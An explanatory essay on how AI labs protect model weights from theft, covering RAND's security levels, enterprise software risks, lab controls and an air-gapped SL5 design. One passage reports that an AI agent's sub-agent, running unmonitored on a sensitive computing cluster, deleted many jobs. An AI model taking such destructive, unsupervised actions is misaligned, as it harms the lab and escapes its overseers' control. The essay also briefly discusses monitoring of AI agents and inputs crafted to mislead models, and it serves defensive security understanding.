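# Commodity enterprise software and the protection of AI model weights

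## Model weights, enterprise software and the five security levels

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, guard their weights closely. OpenAI lists hardware-backed security, strong cryptography and a "zero-trust" design among the protections around its models. In a zero-trust design, systems check every request, including those from inside the network.

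The people who build and run the models also need email, shared documents, sign-in and remote access. Labs use enterprise software for these, meaning products that a supplier sells to many organisations. Intruders have used flaws in such products to get into government networks, including the network of a plant that makes parts for US nuclear weapons. A lab may therefore protect its weights with strong controls while the staff who can pass those controls depend on software that intruders have already exploited elsewhere. Security specialists disagree quite sharply about how much this endangers the weights.

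### What a thief would get

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that a computer gradually adjusts during training until the model's output is good. Together they encode what the model can do. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, introduced most of the vocabulary used in this debate. It concentrated on the weights because they combine the data, research and computing that make a model expensive in one object. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models.

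A thief pays none of that but needs computers to run the stolen copy, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a US cent for about 750 words of output at 2024 prices. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the layout that the weights fit into, which an expert might be able to work out from the weights themselves.

Nobody can recall a stolen copy of a model. A lab that serves its model over the internet can refuse a request, close an account or withdraw the model, but these controls run on the lab's own machines and don't affect a stolen file. The thief can copy it again or publish it, and once a model is public, guarding the remaining copies achieves nothing. RAND counted at least one leading model, and perhaps two, that had leaked permanently by 2024, citing press coverage of a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024.

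*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's work to research know-how, such as a better training method. According to the paper, a stolen weight file gives an adversary "immediate, deployable capability", whereas know-how is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to act on it. For such an adversary, know-how may be worth more than any single model, since it improves every model that follows. It is also scattered across code, documents, collaboration tools and people's heads. An intruder in a lab's file-sharing system can therefore do serious damage, and the lab can lose a good part of its lead even if its weights are perfectly protected.

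The size of model weights makes them harder to steal. A secret memo fits in an email or in somebody's memory, but RAND estimated that the weights of frontier models take up terabytes and expected them to grow. A two-terabyte file takes about 44 hours to send at 100 megabits per second. An output cap is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. With a cap of 1 megabit per second, sending the same file takes about 185 days. RAND's interviewees disagreed strongly about output caps. Some thought they were an extremely useful safeguard that would barely disturb legitimate work, and others thought they were ineffective and ruinous to that work.

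Attackers benefit from the fact that model weights can't stay locked away like a document in a safe, since a lab can earn money or advance research with a model only while its weights are loaded on machines. RAND listed five settings in which a lab has to protect the weights: training, research on trained models, the lab's own internal use, the public service, and installations that a separate organisation runs for itself. Most of the people and programs in those settings only need to send the model questions and get answers, which a narrow interface allows without giving them the weights. RAND therefore judged weights easier to protect than training data or architecture. That advantage disappears if a less protected copy exists elsewhere in the company.

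### The software around the weights

Labs publish little about their internal tools. The fullest account, OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), is two and a half years old and describes the supercomputers on which the company trains its models.

Sign-in on those systems relied on Entra ID, a Microsoft product that OpenAI uses as its identity provider, the service that checks who users are and confirms their identities to other systems. An identity provider holds no weights, but every system that trusts it will admit any user whose identity it confirms.

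In 2024, OpenAI's research systems ran on Azure, Microsoft's rented computing service, with Kubernetes, open-source software that starts and supervises programs across many machines. The storage that held research weights admitted only requests that Azure had authenticated and authorised, so a commercial supplier's products helped protect the weights themselves. OpenAI also required more than one person to approve access to weight storage, through a tool it had built in-house. Access to sensitive resources expired after a set time, and outgoing traffic could go only to destinations on an approved list. OpenAI kept the details of its detection systems secret, so outsiders cannot judge them.

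Researchers connected through a VPN, an encrypted tunnel from a user's computer into a private network. Remote-access products like this are in an awkward position because they must accept connections from outside and they give access to the network behind them. OpenAI did not name the email, chat or file-sharing products that its staff use. Such products hold messages and documents, so they give access to know-how and to the accounts of the people who write it down, but not directly to weight storage unless somebody connects them to it.

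Much of this software is used across the whole industry. In a marketing post, Cisco (2026) announced that OpenAI runs on its network software and added that the same open-source base underlies the Kubernetes services of every major cloud company. Wide use means that more people examine the software, but also that one serious flaw in the base would affect all of these companies at once.

Labs also pass some of their data to connected services run by other companies. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) describes a breach at Mixpanel, an analytics firm that OpenAI used to study visits to its developer website. An attacker got into Mixpanel's systems and exported the names, email addresses, rough locations and browser details of some OpenAI customers. The attacker did not enter OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI dropped the supplier. Mixpanel could lose only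 the data OpenAI had given it, which here was contact data, but OpenAI warned customers that the stolen details could make fraudulent messages to them more convincing.

RAND distinguished flaws in one target's own systems from flaws in widely used software. Flaws in widely used software are harder to find but much more valuable, because a state that has found one can reuse it in many operations with very little extra effort. Each use risks exposing the flaw, so the state has a reason to use it sparingly. A lab that writes its own tools avoids these shared flaws but risks introducing flaws of its own, and RAND advised organisations with modest security budgets to stay with existing products.

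### From a foothold to the weights

A foothold is an intruder's first working access inside an organisation's network, and it may be a single laptop. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) describes an example from May 2026, when a malicious version of a common open-source library reached two employees' devices. The intruders then got into some of the internal code repositories those employees could open and took a limited amount of credential material, the passwords and keys that programs use to identify themselves. The repositories also held the certificates that prove an app comes from OpenAI, so the company had to replace them.

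OpenAI isolated the devices, ended the users' sessions and changed the credentials. Working with an outside forensics firm, it found no evidence that the intruders had reached its production systems or its intellectual property. This is the company's own account, but it is fairly specific and includes the unflattering detail that the two devices had not yet received new settings that would have blocked the malicious package. The company had sped up its rollout of such controls after a similar problem a month earlier, which it reported in *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026).

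Intruders often first get in through a software flaw. When the maker learns of a flaw, it normally issues a patch, an update that protects customers from that flaw once they install it. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before the maker has a fix, so customers can't protect themselves by updating. Many intrusions happen without a zero-day. According to RAND, the breach of LastPass, a password manager, began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer, and a patch for it had been available for more than two years.

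How far an intruder gets after the foothold depends largely on segmentation, the division of a network into parts so that access to one does not give access to the others. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes controls the company added so that the compromise of one program or supporting service would not, by itself, open a way to the internet or to other internal networks. The controls were meant to contain the risky programs that OpenAI runs itself, including those its models write, but the same principle applies to a human intruder. Exceptions weaken segmentation, and a shared sign-in system or administration tool is an exception by design.

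An air gap goes further by removing every network connection between a system and the outside world. In the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) propose one for the most dangerous models. The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from labs, government and data centres. Staff would develop and train models on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, programs could access the weights directly only on a smaller group of machines called the weight enclave. Ordinary email and cloud products could not connect to the network. An air gap still does not guarantee security, and RAND included digital access to air-gapped networks among the attacks that a lab should consider.

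### RAND's scale of attackers and protections

People who disagree about weight security often have different attackers in mind, such as an amateur hacker or a foreign intelligence service. RAND tried to resolve this with two matching scales. Operational capacity (OC) grades the attacker and security level (SL) grades the protection, so SL3, for example, is meant to stop OC3 attackers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduced both sets of definitions in 2026, but they write "WSL" for the weight levels to distinguish them from a parallel scale for know-how. The older "SL" remains the usual label.

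| Grade | The attacker (OC) | The protection (SL) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts. About one person with some limited security expertise, several days, up to $1,000, no existing infrastructure or access. Includes hobbyists and untargeted mass attacks. | Can likely stop amateur attempts. |
| 2 | Professional opportunistic efforts. About one broadly capable security professional, several weeks, up to $10,000, personal attack infrastructure but no access. | Can likely stop most professional attacks that are untargeted or of moderate effort. |
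| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders. About ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million, major infrastructure but no access; or an insider with far fewer means and real access. | Can likely stop crime syndicates or insiders. |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions. About 100 people with varied skills, including spying and physical operations, a year, up to $10 million, and state help such as legal cover. | Can likely stop most of these standard operations. |
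| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions. About 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, and access built up over decades. | Could plausibly claim to stop most of these top-priority operations. |

The grades describe operations, so the same country can appear in more than one row. RAND estimates that the strongest states can each mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the few they care about most. An OC5 operation has ten times the workforce of an OC4 operation and a hundred times the budget. Thiergart and colleagues take OC5 as their threat, with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years of work and up to $1 billion, on top of the infrastructure a state already has. They expect labs to attract operations of this kind as they approach fully automated AI research, because a model that can do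 that research could speed up all later AI development. Outsiders cannot check whether any lab is already a target at this level, because intelligence priorities are secret.

RAND warned against judging a system's security by the dollar cost of breaking into it. A state reuses tools and access it has already paid for, so its next operation may cost far less than the full price.

The words "likely" and "most" in the protection column leave room for failure, and the chance of at least one failure grows with repeated attempts. If a defence defeats 95 of every 100 operations of a given kind, the chance that at least one of twenty independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. At SL5 the claim weakens further, from a system that "can likely" stop its attackers to one that somebody could plausibly claim can stop them.

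### Where the scale comes from

RAND based all this on expert judgement. Its researchers interviewed 32 people, according to their methods chapter (their conclusion gives 31). The interviewees were six information security specialists from national security agencies, six prominent figures in the security industry, 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies (eight of them in security), four independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats. The team used these interviews and published sources to compile a list of 38 ways an attacker might steal weights, in nine categories that range from running unauthorised code to bribing staff and armed break-ins. A method normally needed evidence of real use to be listed, but the team accepted a few on the word of several experts, and some AI-specific ones because most of the experts who commented thought them likely to be used in future.

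The experts then scored how feasible each route was for each grade of attacker, from 1 to 5, assuming the victim was an average technology company. The published scores are a rough centre of their opinions, not a calculated average. The team generally placed each protective measure at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the matching route, and revised the lists over several rounds of comment. The experts rated eight routes as feasible only for OC4 or OC5 attackers, and a company used to defending against criminals is most likely to overlook these.

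The people RAND interviewed largely agreed about the lowest security levels but not about the highest. More interviews would not fix this, because many of the national security specialists said that the great majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. This leaves the least evidence where the stakes are highest. The interviews also gave a lot of weight to the views of lab staff, who know the systems best and would bear the burden of any recommendation.

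Each security level is defined by the kind of attacker it aims to stop. For each level RAND also lists measures, from routine password and update rules at the lowest level to a completely isolated network at the highest. Each list is a benchmark, an estimate of the minimum that a system meeting the aim would contain. RAND describes the benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and offers them to inform security teams' decisions, not to replace them. A lab could carry out every item on the SL3 list and still lose its weights to a criminal gang through a gap the list doesn't cover, and another lab could be equally safe with somewhat different measures. So when a company announces that it has reached a level, it is worth asking whether it has completed the list or has reason to think it would withstand the kind of attack that level is meant to stop. Thiergart and colleagues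 do call their draft a standard, but it is a preliminary version that concentrates on measures a lab must plan years ahead, such as buildings and hardware.

RAND's interviewees disagreed most about what SL4 and SL5 would require. Their answers ranged from the claim that the SL3 list is enough against any attacker to the claim that no system will ever be much of an obstacle to a top-priority state operation. Three views have grown out of that disagreement. The first is that a lab can protect its weights well enough with commercial products if it hardens them properly and monitors them closely. The second is that the weights belong on a network that enterprise software cannot reach, because some of that software will always fail. The third and most pessimistic is that no lab can hold out against a state that makes the theft a top priority, however the lab arranges its networks.

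## The view that hardened commercial products can protect weights well enough

People who hold this view expect intruders to get into some email servers and remote-access products. They argue that the weights can still be protected if the lab sets up its commercial products carefully, keeps them up to date, and adds a second layer of controls around the weights that an intruder with an ordinary employee's access can't get through. A breach would then end much as OpenAI says its May 2026 breach did, with stolen credentials and a clean-up but no sign that anyone reached the company's most valuable files.

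### Why a lab would buy its software

A large supplier can pay for full-time teams that look for flaws, write patches and watch for attacks on thousands of customers. A lab that wrote its own email or sign-in system would have to do all of that with its own engineers, and would see only the attacks on its own network. With cloud products, the supplier usually installs the patches too, so busy customers don't delay them. The US Energy Department credited its cloud services with limiting the damage from an intrusion in 2025.

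RAND supports part of this argument. It advised organisations with modest budgets to stay with existing products because it thought that building their own security tools was more likely to add flaws than fix them, and it noted that modern platforms and cloud providers include many protections. But this advice is for SL1, which RAND considers reliable against only the most trivial attackers, and frontier labs can spend far more. OpenAI built its own approval tool for weight storage, and a small program with one job is probably easier to check than a product with thousands of features. The case for buying is therefore good for email and document software, where a lab has no special expertise, but weaker for the few programs that control access to the weights. At SL3, RAND wants any code that handles the weights to include as little outside code as possible.

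When many labs use the same few suppliers, governments can also raise the standard for all of them at once. In *Frontier Model Security*, Anthropic suggested that governments write security requirements into their contracts with AI companies and cloud providers. Because many labs rent their computers from US cloud companies, these requirements would work much like a general regulation and could take effect sooner.

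Many intrusions involve no zero-day, so ordinary good practice stops a lot of them. RAND's SL2 list is largely that practice applied without gaps. Staff use strong passwords plus a second proof of identity, so a stolen password alone doesn't open an account. Email security tools catch some of the phishing emails that trick people into giving up passwords. The security team checks that machines have installed their updates, which fixes flaws that already have a patch, like the one behind the LastPass breach. RAND raises the pace of updates from "moderately frequent" at SL1 to "very frequent" at SL3. The lab also reviews its suppliers' security and pays outsiders to test its own.

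At SL2, RAND worries most about gaps, such as an old server or a group of accounts that the security rules were never applied to. Several of its experts thought these basics were critical to strong security well beyond SL2. But the SL2 threat model leaves out insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

### The ring around the weights

A lab can't protect copies it doesn't know about. At SL2, RAND recommends that a lab store every copy of the weights on a limited number of monitored servers and keep them off laptops and other local devices, so that an intruder on an employee's laptop finds no weight file there. RAND treats this central storage as a precondition for many other controls.

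At SL3 the lab also keeps the weights, and the data that secures them, on dedicated devices, which keeps enterprise software away from them as much as possible. These devices don't need a mail program or a chat client, so a flaw in those products gives an intruder no direct way in. RAND's theme at this level is reducing the attack surface, meaning all the points at which an attacker could try to get in. It quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who says that for a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability" and that finding a particular bug is a detail. This is a problem for anyone who relies on enterprise software, because products built to suit thousands of organisations tend to have many features and therefore a large attack surface.

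RAND also wants as few people as possible to have authorised access. This reduces the danger from disgruntled employees and from outsiders who take over an employee's account or device, since most accounts then give no access to the weights. Even people with authorised access would reach the weights only through a narrow interface, so an intruder using a researcher's account couldn't simply copy the file.

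Sensitive actions at SL3 need approval from more than one person, so a single stolen account or dishonest employee is not enough to carry them out. This protection is weaker if approvers stop paying attention. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic described a similar problem with employees who approve commands written by its coding agent. Nearly all the commands are harmless, and the company thinks this is probably why reviewers have become less careful. Reviewers may look harder at requests for access to weights, which are presumably rarer and more alarming than routine commands, but a lab that makes such requests every day would be teaching its staff to approve them without checking.

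RAND's SL3 list also includes a software inventory, a record of every program the lab uses. When a supplier announces a serious flaw, the lab can look up which machines have the product and fix or disconnect them, without having to search for them. RAND adds that the security of the supply chain should match the lab's own. A lab can demand that from a small contractor, but it has much less power over a giant software company with many other customers.

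The last of these measures is two independent security layers. RAND reasons that a lab at SL3 must assume its attackers have something unexpected, such as a zero-day, an insider's access or a better knowledge of the system than its developers have. Making the layers independent is the hard part. As an invented example, suppose each layer fails against one attempt in ten. If the failures are unrelated, both layers fail against one attempt in a hundred. But if both layers trust the same sign-in service, and one attempt in twenty defeats that service and so gets past both, the chance that both fail rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.1, or about 6 per cent. The shared service accounts for more than four-fifths of that risk, so improving either layer hardly changes the total. A lab can own many security products and still have something close to one layer if they all trust the same sign-in service.

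Some of the stronger measures in RAND's benchmarks, including isolated weight storage and output caps, start only at SL4. A lab that meets the SL3 benchmark may therefore still keep its weights on a cloud network, protected mostly by software controls.

### Anthropic's ten controls

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows what such a ring looks like at a working lab. Its weight-security appendix lists ten controls, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog rud.is. Anthropic listed the same ten in February, when it explained what each one was for.

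Half of them make stolen passwords and sessions less useful:

- **Hardware security keys.** Staff sign in with a physical token that works only with the genuine website, so a fake login page can't collect anything reusable.
- **Device authorisation.** Only approved devices that Anthropic manages can sign in to systems containing weights. A correct password typed into somebody else's computer fails.
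- **Hourly re-authentication.** Privileged cloud accounts have to prove their identity again every hour, which limits how long a stolen session lasts.
- **Network source policies.** Systems reject operations on sensitive resources if the request comes from outside approved network locations, even when the credentials are valid.
- **Binary allowlisting.** Employee devices run only software that Anthropic has approved in advance. This can block malware, including programs that steal credentials, however it arrived. It does less about flaws in the approved programs themselves, and the company's own office software is necessarily on the approved list.

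Three more controls apply to the weights directly. Two-party control means that a second employee must approve any request to access them. Cloud storage restrictions stop anyone from writing weights, by mistake or on purpose, to storage outside Anthropic's perimeter. Anthropic enforces these restrictions with the cloud provider's policy tools, so they are only as reliable as the provider. Egress bandwidth controls serve as an output cap, but Anthropic describes them as network-level restrictions, whereas RAND's SL4 measure is enforced in hardware. The difference matters if an intruder controls the network's management software.

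The remaining two controls, network segmentation and centralised monitoring, apply to the systems around the weights. Anthropic segments its network by how sensitive each environment is. Monitoring collects logs from the whole infrastructure and automatically flags unusual patterns. Most of the other controls depend on monitoring to some extent. For example, a bandwidth limit that delays a thief for weeks is useful only if somebody notices the theft in that time.

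Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls, and as rud.is points out, the report does not identify which six. In the February list, only two-party control had a redaction. The increase might mean that the company found more weaknesses, or only that it wrote more of them down. Hiding weaknesses from attackers is reasonable, but it means outsiders know that the controls exist without knowing how much they cover, and controls like these tend to fail because of gaps in coverage.

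rud.is describes an incident from the August report in which an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic's automated monitoring of AI use did not cover the work of the agent or the sub-agents it started. One sub-agent deleted a large number of jobs, and the company learned of the agents only because of the damage. Anthropic believes this was an accident, though it has no record to confirm that, and it has since added controls that would very likely have prevented it. The monitoring that missed the agents is separate from the security logs among the ten controls. However, an unmonitored part of a sensitive cluster would be useful to an intruder, and as of August the monitoring still did not cover every employee or all use of such clusters.

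Another incident went as the first view predicts. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key that let them send requests to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview. That model was reachable for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody reached the weights. The key let the contractors use the models but not copy them, which is the purpose of a narrow interface. This is fairly weak evidence, because nothing suggests that the contractors were after the weights, and two weeks is a long time for the access to go unnoticed.

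Anthropic's published plans also cover everyday software more directly than the ten controls do. Its policy page lists non-binding safeguards from October 2024 (Anthropic, 2026), including automated scans to build a full software inventory, scans of incoming software packages, and a rule that cuts off devices that fall behind on critical updates until they catch up. The company also planned to plant fake model weights as bait that would set off an alarm if anyone touched them. Such bait helps against a zero-day because it reveals what intruders do, whatever flaw let them in.

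The approvals and time limits that OpenAI described in 2024 are similar to Anthropic's, though OpenAI restricted outgoing data by destination, while Anthropic restricts speed and storage location. OpenAI has also stressed the narrow interface, saying in a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* that outside parties get its most capable models through an online interface so that the weights remain controlled. This addresses access by customers, but not what an intruder could do with an employee's account, which the approvals and time limits have to restrict.

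### The attackers left out of scope

Anthropic calls these protections ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which is different from RAND's SL3. In the February report, Anthropic said that ASL-3 protects weights against most non-state attackers, such as criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It excluded from scope state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company, roughly ten non-state groups with the resources of a state and the ability to build new zero-day attacks, and sophisticated insiders.

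Anthropic's ASL-3 standard does not cover sophisticated insiders, defined as anyone who has lasting access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process model weights. This presumably includes many of the people who run and study the models. RAND's SL3 aims to stop insiders as well as crime syndicates, so a lab could fully meet its ASL-3 commitment and still fall short of SL3. Until May 2025, the ASL-3 exclusion covered only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but Anthropic then amended a footnote to widen it.

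A LessWrong post, *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, argues that weights on a cloud provider's machines are at most as secure as the provider. (The RSP is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out Anthropic's safety commitments.) Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied briefly that the May 2025 change dealt with the concern. The critic who wrote the post took this to mean that Anthropic treats a cloud provider's employees as insiders and its executives as sophisticated insiders, who are now out of scope. That is one reading of a very short answer. If it is right, Anthropic's promise no longer covers part of the supplier risk, but the risk remains because the company serves its main models through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly.

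By August, according to rud.is, Anthropic was saying that no frontier developer, itself included, meets the bar for stopping sophisticated insiders and states with new chains of zero-days. Anthropic has made a related admission about misuse of its models, as opposed to theft, writing in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one company alone would probably find it difficult or impossible to achieve strong protection against state-level actors.

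Anthropic's version of this view is much more modest than that of the RAND interviewees who thought the SL3 list would be enough against any attacker. It covers criminals, and perhaps state hackers who reach the company through broad campaigns. It does not cover a state that targets the lab specifically and uses a zero-day in an email or remote-access product to get in. It is consistent to believe that hardened commercial products are good enough for today's models but won't be for a model that such a state badly wants.

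Anthropic expects protecting weights to get harder, and rud.is reports three reasons. New computing capacity keeps coming online at providers whose security varies, giving attackers more targets. AI models, which attackers can use too, are improving faster than defences. Theft is also becoming more attractive as other ways of gaining a model's abilities are restricted. Anthropic now checks customers more closely and makes it harder to distil its models (train a cheaper model on their answers). These measures make it harder to use Claude without safeguards through ordinary access, while a stolen copy has no safeguards. The third reason is a problem for the first view, because success in one part of a lab's security gives attackers more reason to target another.

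In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, Anthropic says it will maintain its protections but can't guarantee any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. Its main response is more hardening. It argues that security is only as strong as its weakest link, so a lab has to get many small things right. In May 2026 it delayed a project on extremely secure research environments to put more people on hardening, which it expected to benefit safety more. It also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, although by October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

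The hardening goal is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements by 1 July 2027. If security depends on the weakest point, the unfinished improvements could matter more than the finished ones. The date is also late by Anthropic's own forecast, in the same roadmap, that its systems could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027.

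## The view that weights need a network that enterprise software cannot reach

Anthropic's ten controls are not meant to stop a state that targets the company using a new software flaw. People who hold the second view plan for that attacker. They start from a judgement RAND published beside its SL5 list in 2024, that nobody could at that time use off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

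RAND had some evidence that serious flaws keep turning up even in heavily examined software. Over nine years, researchers had found 21 high-severity flaws in OpenSSL, which many websites use to encrypt their traffic. Attackers often know of such flaws long before the makers do, so RAND expected capable states to hold several unreported ones at any time. The judgement is still an expert opinion, two and a half years old, and it does not apply to systems without an internet connection or to products built specially for the purpose.

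### From the judgement to a separate network

The case for a separate network follows closely from RAND's judgement. If a state will sometimes get into a lab's mail server, sign-in service or remote-access product, the lab can't know in advance which one or when. A lab can recover from the theft of an email archive, though not without harm, but it has no way to recall stolen weights. It should therefore design its systems so that the weights stay safe even when any one of those products is breached.

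Isolating the weights also requires isolating every system that can change who has access to them, including the sign-in service, the administration tools, the system that installs updates and the store of encryption keys. If any of these is an ordinary product on the ordinary company network, an intruder who controls it is already part of the way to the weights, even if the lab guards the storage well.

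Adding more layers, as people who hold the first view would suggest, has limited effect when the layers share a dependency. In the previous section's invented example, two layers that trusted the same sign-in service both failed about 6 per cent of the time. Four such layers would all fail about 5.01 per cent of the time, and eight about 5.00 per cent. No number of layers can bring the rate below 5 per cent, because they all rely on the shared service. Without it, four layers that each fail one time in ten would all fail once in 10,000 attempts. That figure is too optimistic for real layers, which always share something, such as a building, a supplier or an administrator, but a lab can get closer to it by removing shared dependencies.

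### RAND's measures at SL4 and SL5

RAND turned this reasoning into two lists, each of which includes everything at the levels below it. These are the parts that bear most on enterprise software:

| | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the weights sit | Machines used for nothing else, with a few managed connections | A completely isolated network, or sealed hardware modules that never release the weights |
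| Data allowed out | About 5 per cent of the weights' size a year, over all network connections, enforced in hardware | From an isolated network, at most 50 gigabytes a month by any means, with several people approving each removal |
| Software | Only reviewed and approved applications on devices with access | Only software that the lab builds itself or gets from an extremely reliable source |
| Independent layers | Four | Eight |

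The protected machines at SL4 can be a single device or an entire data centre. In the second case, the lab's own offices count as part of the outside world. RAND doubted that a standard cloud service could meet this requirement, though it thought a specially arranged one might. It ruled out any cloud arrangement that does not give the lab's hardware at least its own room. This conflicts with the first view, whose supporters count the large cloud suppliers among a lab's strengths.

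For a model of two terabytes, the SL4 output cap allows about 100 gigabytes a year, or 5 per cent of the model's size. That is about 25 kilobits per second. A cap of 1 megabit per second, 40 times higher, would already delay a thief by half a year. RAND set the cap lower because a reduced copy of a model may still work well, and it advised labs to set limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are. On that assumption, the SL4 cap would delay a thief by about two years. RAND offered the 5 per cent figure only as an example and called for more research on the right number.

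Confidential computing is meant to protect weights while they are in use. A lab can encrypt its weights in storage, but a computer normally has to decrypt them to use them, and anyone who controls that computer can then read them. Confidential computing decrypts the weights inside a protected area of the chip that the rest of the machine cannot read. Under RAND's conditions for using it with weights, the chip must create the key inside the protected area and keep it there, run only code that the lab has audited and signed, and output only the model's answers. It must also resist physical attack, which the protected areas in AI chips did not do in 2024. Confidential computing was one of the very few measures on which the experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed.

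The SL4 rule on approved applications would exclude much more than mail and chat programs. RAND thought that the popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail a strict review because they rely on so much other code. A lab would have to write its own or spend a great deal on securing the existing ones. RAND also asked for proof, to a recognised standard, of how each program was built. That proof shows where a program came from but not whether its maker put something malicious in it.

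At SL4, RAND no longer relies on software or general-purpose hardware to enforce critical protections. An intruder who has taken over the machine that enforces a software limit on outgoing data may be able to change that limit, but cannot remotely increase the physical capacity of a cable. For the same reason, RAND says that connections between the protected machines and everything else should run through simple chips that cannot execute arbitrary programs, and that security logs should travel over one-way links so that nobody can edit them afterwards. Hardware can have flaws too, so at SL5 RAND asks for mathematical proof that the most critical components work as designed.

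The lab can count a layer only if its security team believes the layer would hold after every other layer had failed completely. The team tests each layer separately and treats the failure of any one as a failure of the whole system.

RAND proposed two ways to store weights at SL5, an isolated network and a sealed module. It expected labs to use the network for training models and for research that needs direct access to the weights. The module was meant for models in daily use and was based on the devices that protect the most valuable encryption keys. It would answer questions and accept limited further training, but its hardware could not output the weights. Enterprise software could then send requests to a model without being able to copy it. RAND considered this design much more robust than its other approaches but knew of no existing example. It concluded that SL5 was not yet possible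 for anyone and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies.

### The SL5 Task Force's design

Thiergart and colleagues developed the isolated-network option in enough detail for a lab to start building it. They wrote their draft, version 0.1 from March 2026, as a set of additions to the US government's main catalogue of security controls. The Task Force does not appear to have published a later version.

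The design has two zones, one inside the other. The outer zone is the air-gapped network, which can cover several sites, including offices in a city such as San Francisco. Every machine on it, however, must be in a room built to the standards that US intelligence agencies use for their most sensitive material. These rooms generally have no windows and allow no wireless devices, cameras, microphones or video-conferencing equipment. Only people with the lab's highest internal clearance can enter without an escort, and two of them must always be present.

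The inner zone consists of the weight enclaves, where the lab trains models, answers questions with them and studies their internal workings. The enclaves run only code that the lab has tested and cryptographically signed, so the machines can reject any altered code. Researchers cannot write and run code there interactively. They can experiment more freely in the outer zone, where code may run without a full human review and AI models can carry out experiments inside confined machines with few privileges. The strictest rules apply to a small number of machines so that most research can go on at closer to its usual speed.

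A hardware output cap limits how much data can leave each enclave. Thiergart and colleagues intend the cap to work even if nobody notices the attempted theft, whereas the first view relies heavily on monitoring. The cap works only if the weights are much larger than the data that legitimately has to leave the enclave. The draft therefore suggests ways to send less, such as discarding a model's intermediate reasoning and sending only its answer, or moving systems that use a lot of data into the enclave. The second suggestion conflicts with another aim of the design, because every system moved in brings more software close to the weights.

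Each enclave has to fit within one facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. A lab moving a full set of weights has to carry it on encrypted disks under guard. This could make it very hard to train one model across several sites, and the draft lists the problem among its main open questions.

The outer zone stretches between sites, so its traffic has to cross cables in the outside world. At both ends of each link, the lab would install encryption devices from at least two manufacturers, one after the other, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. This follows a "Rule of Two" from the US National Security Agency (NSA). These links are where the design still relies on bought products to stop a state attacker. The draft assumes that two manufacturers seldom make the same mistake at the same time.

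Researchers also need to bring in outside text, code and test material. The lab would receive all of it in a staging area physically separate from the internal systems. Software would screen it for harmful content, including text written to corrupt or mislead an AI model, and people would review anything the software flags.

### Three breaches on the ordinary network

Staff at such a lab would still use an ordinary company network for email and for dealing with customers and suppliers. People who hold the second view assume that intruders will sometimes get into that network.

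Attackers who take over a staff laptop get that employee's messages, documents and company accounts, much as intruders got repositories and credentials through two devices at OpenAI in May 2026. They do not get a route to the weights, because the laptop has no connection to the isolated network and the ban on wireless devices keeps it out of the rooms where that network runs. They may well learn who works with the weights, and a state could use that to pressure those people. The draft addresses this danger with background checks, monitoring and a rule that two people must authorise critical operations on the weights.

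Intruders who reach a file-sharing server can take whatever staff have put on it. Thiergart and colleagues want to protect the weights and any research or software that would help a rival build a comparable model, so such material should stay on the isolated network. Keeping it there depends on staff habits as well as physical separation, because a researcher who explains a new training method in an ordinary shared document has taken it outside the air gap.

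Files from the server could also do harm if the lab brings them into the isolated network. They would pass through the staging area first, but Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available detection methods are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. A corrupted file could therefore get in and damage research or a model. To steal the weights, the intruders would also have to get them past the cap on the enclave and out of a network with no outside connection. The design therefore protects better against theft than against sabotage.

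An identity provider is the worst of the three to lose to an attacker on a normal network, because so many other systems trust it. The isolated network should not trust it at all. This is an inference from the air gap, since the draft's section on identification covers how AI chips prove their identity to one another, not how staff sign in. It holds only if the lab runs a second sign-in service inside the gap, with its own accounts, keys and administrators. The locks on the secure rooms must also be independent of the company's ordinary identity provider. Otherwise, an intruder in that provider could weaken a physical barrier that the whole design assumes is sound.

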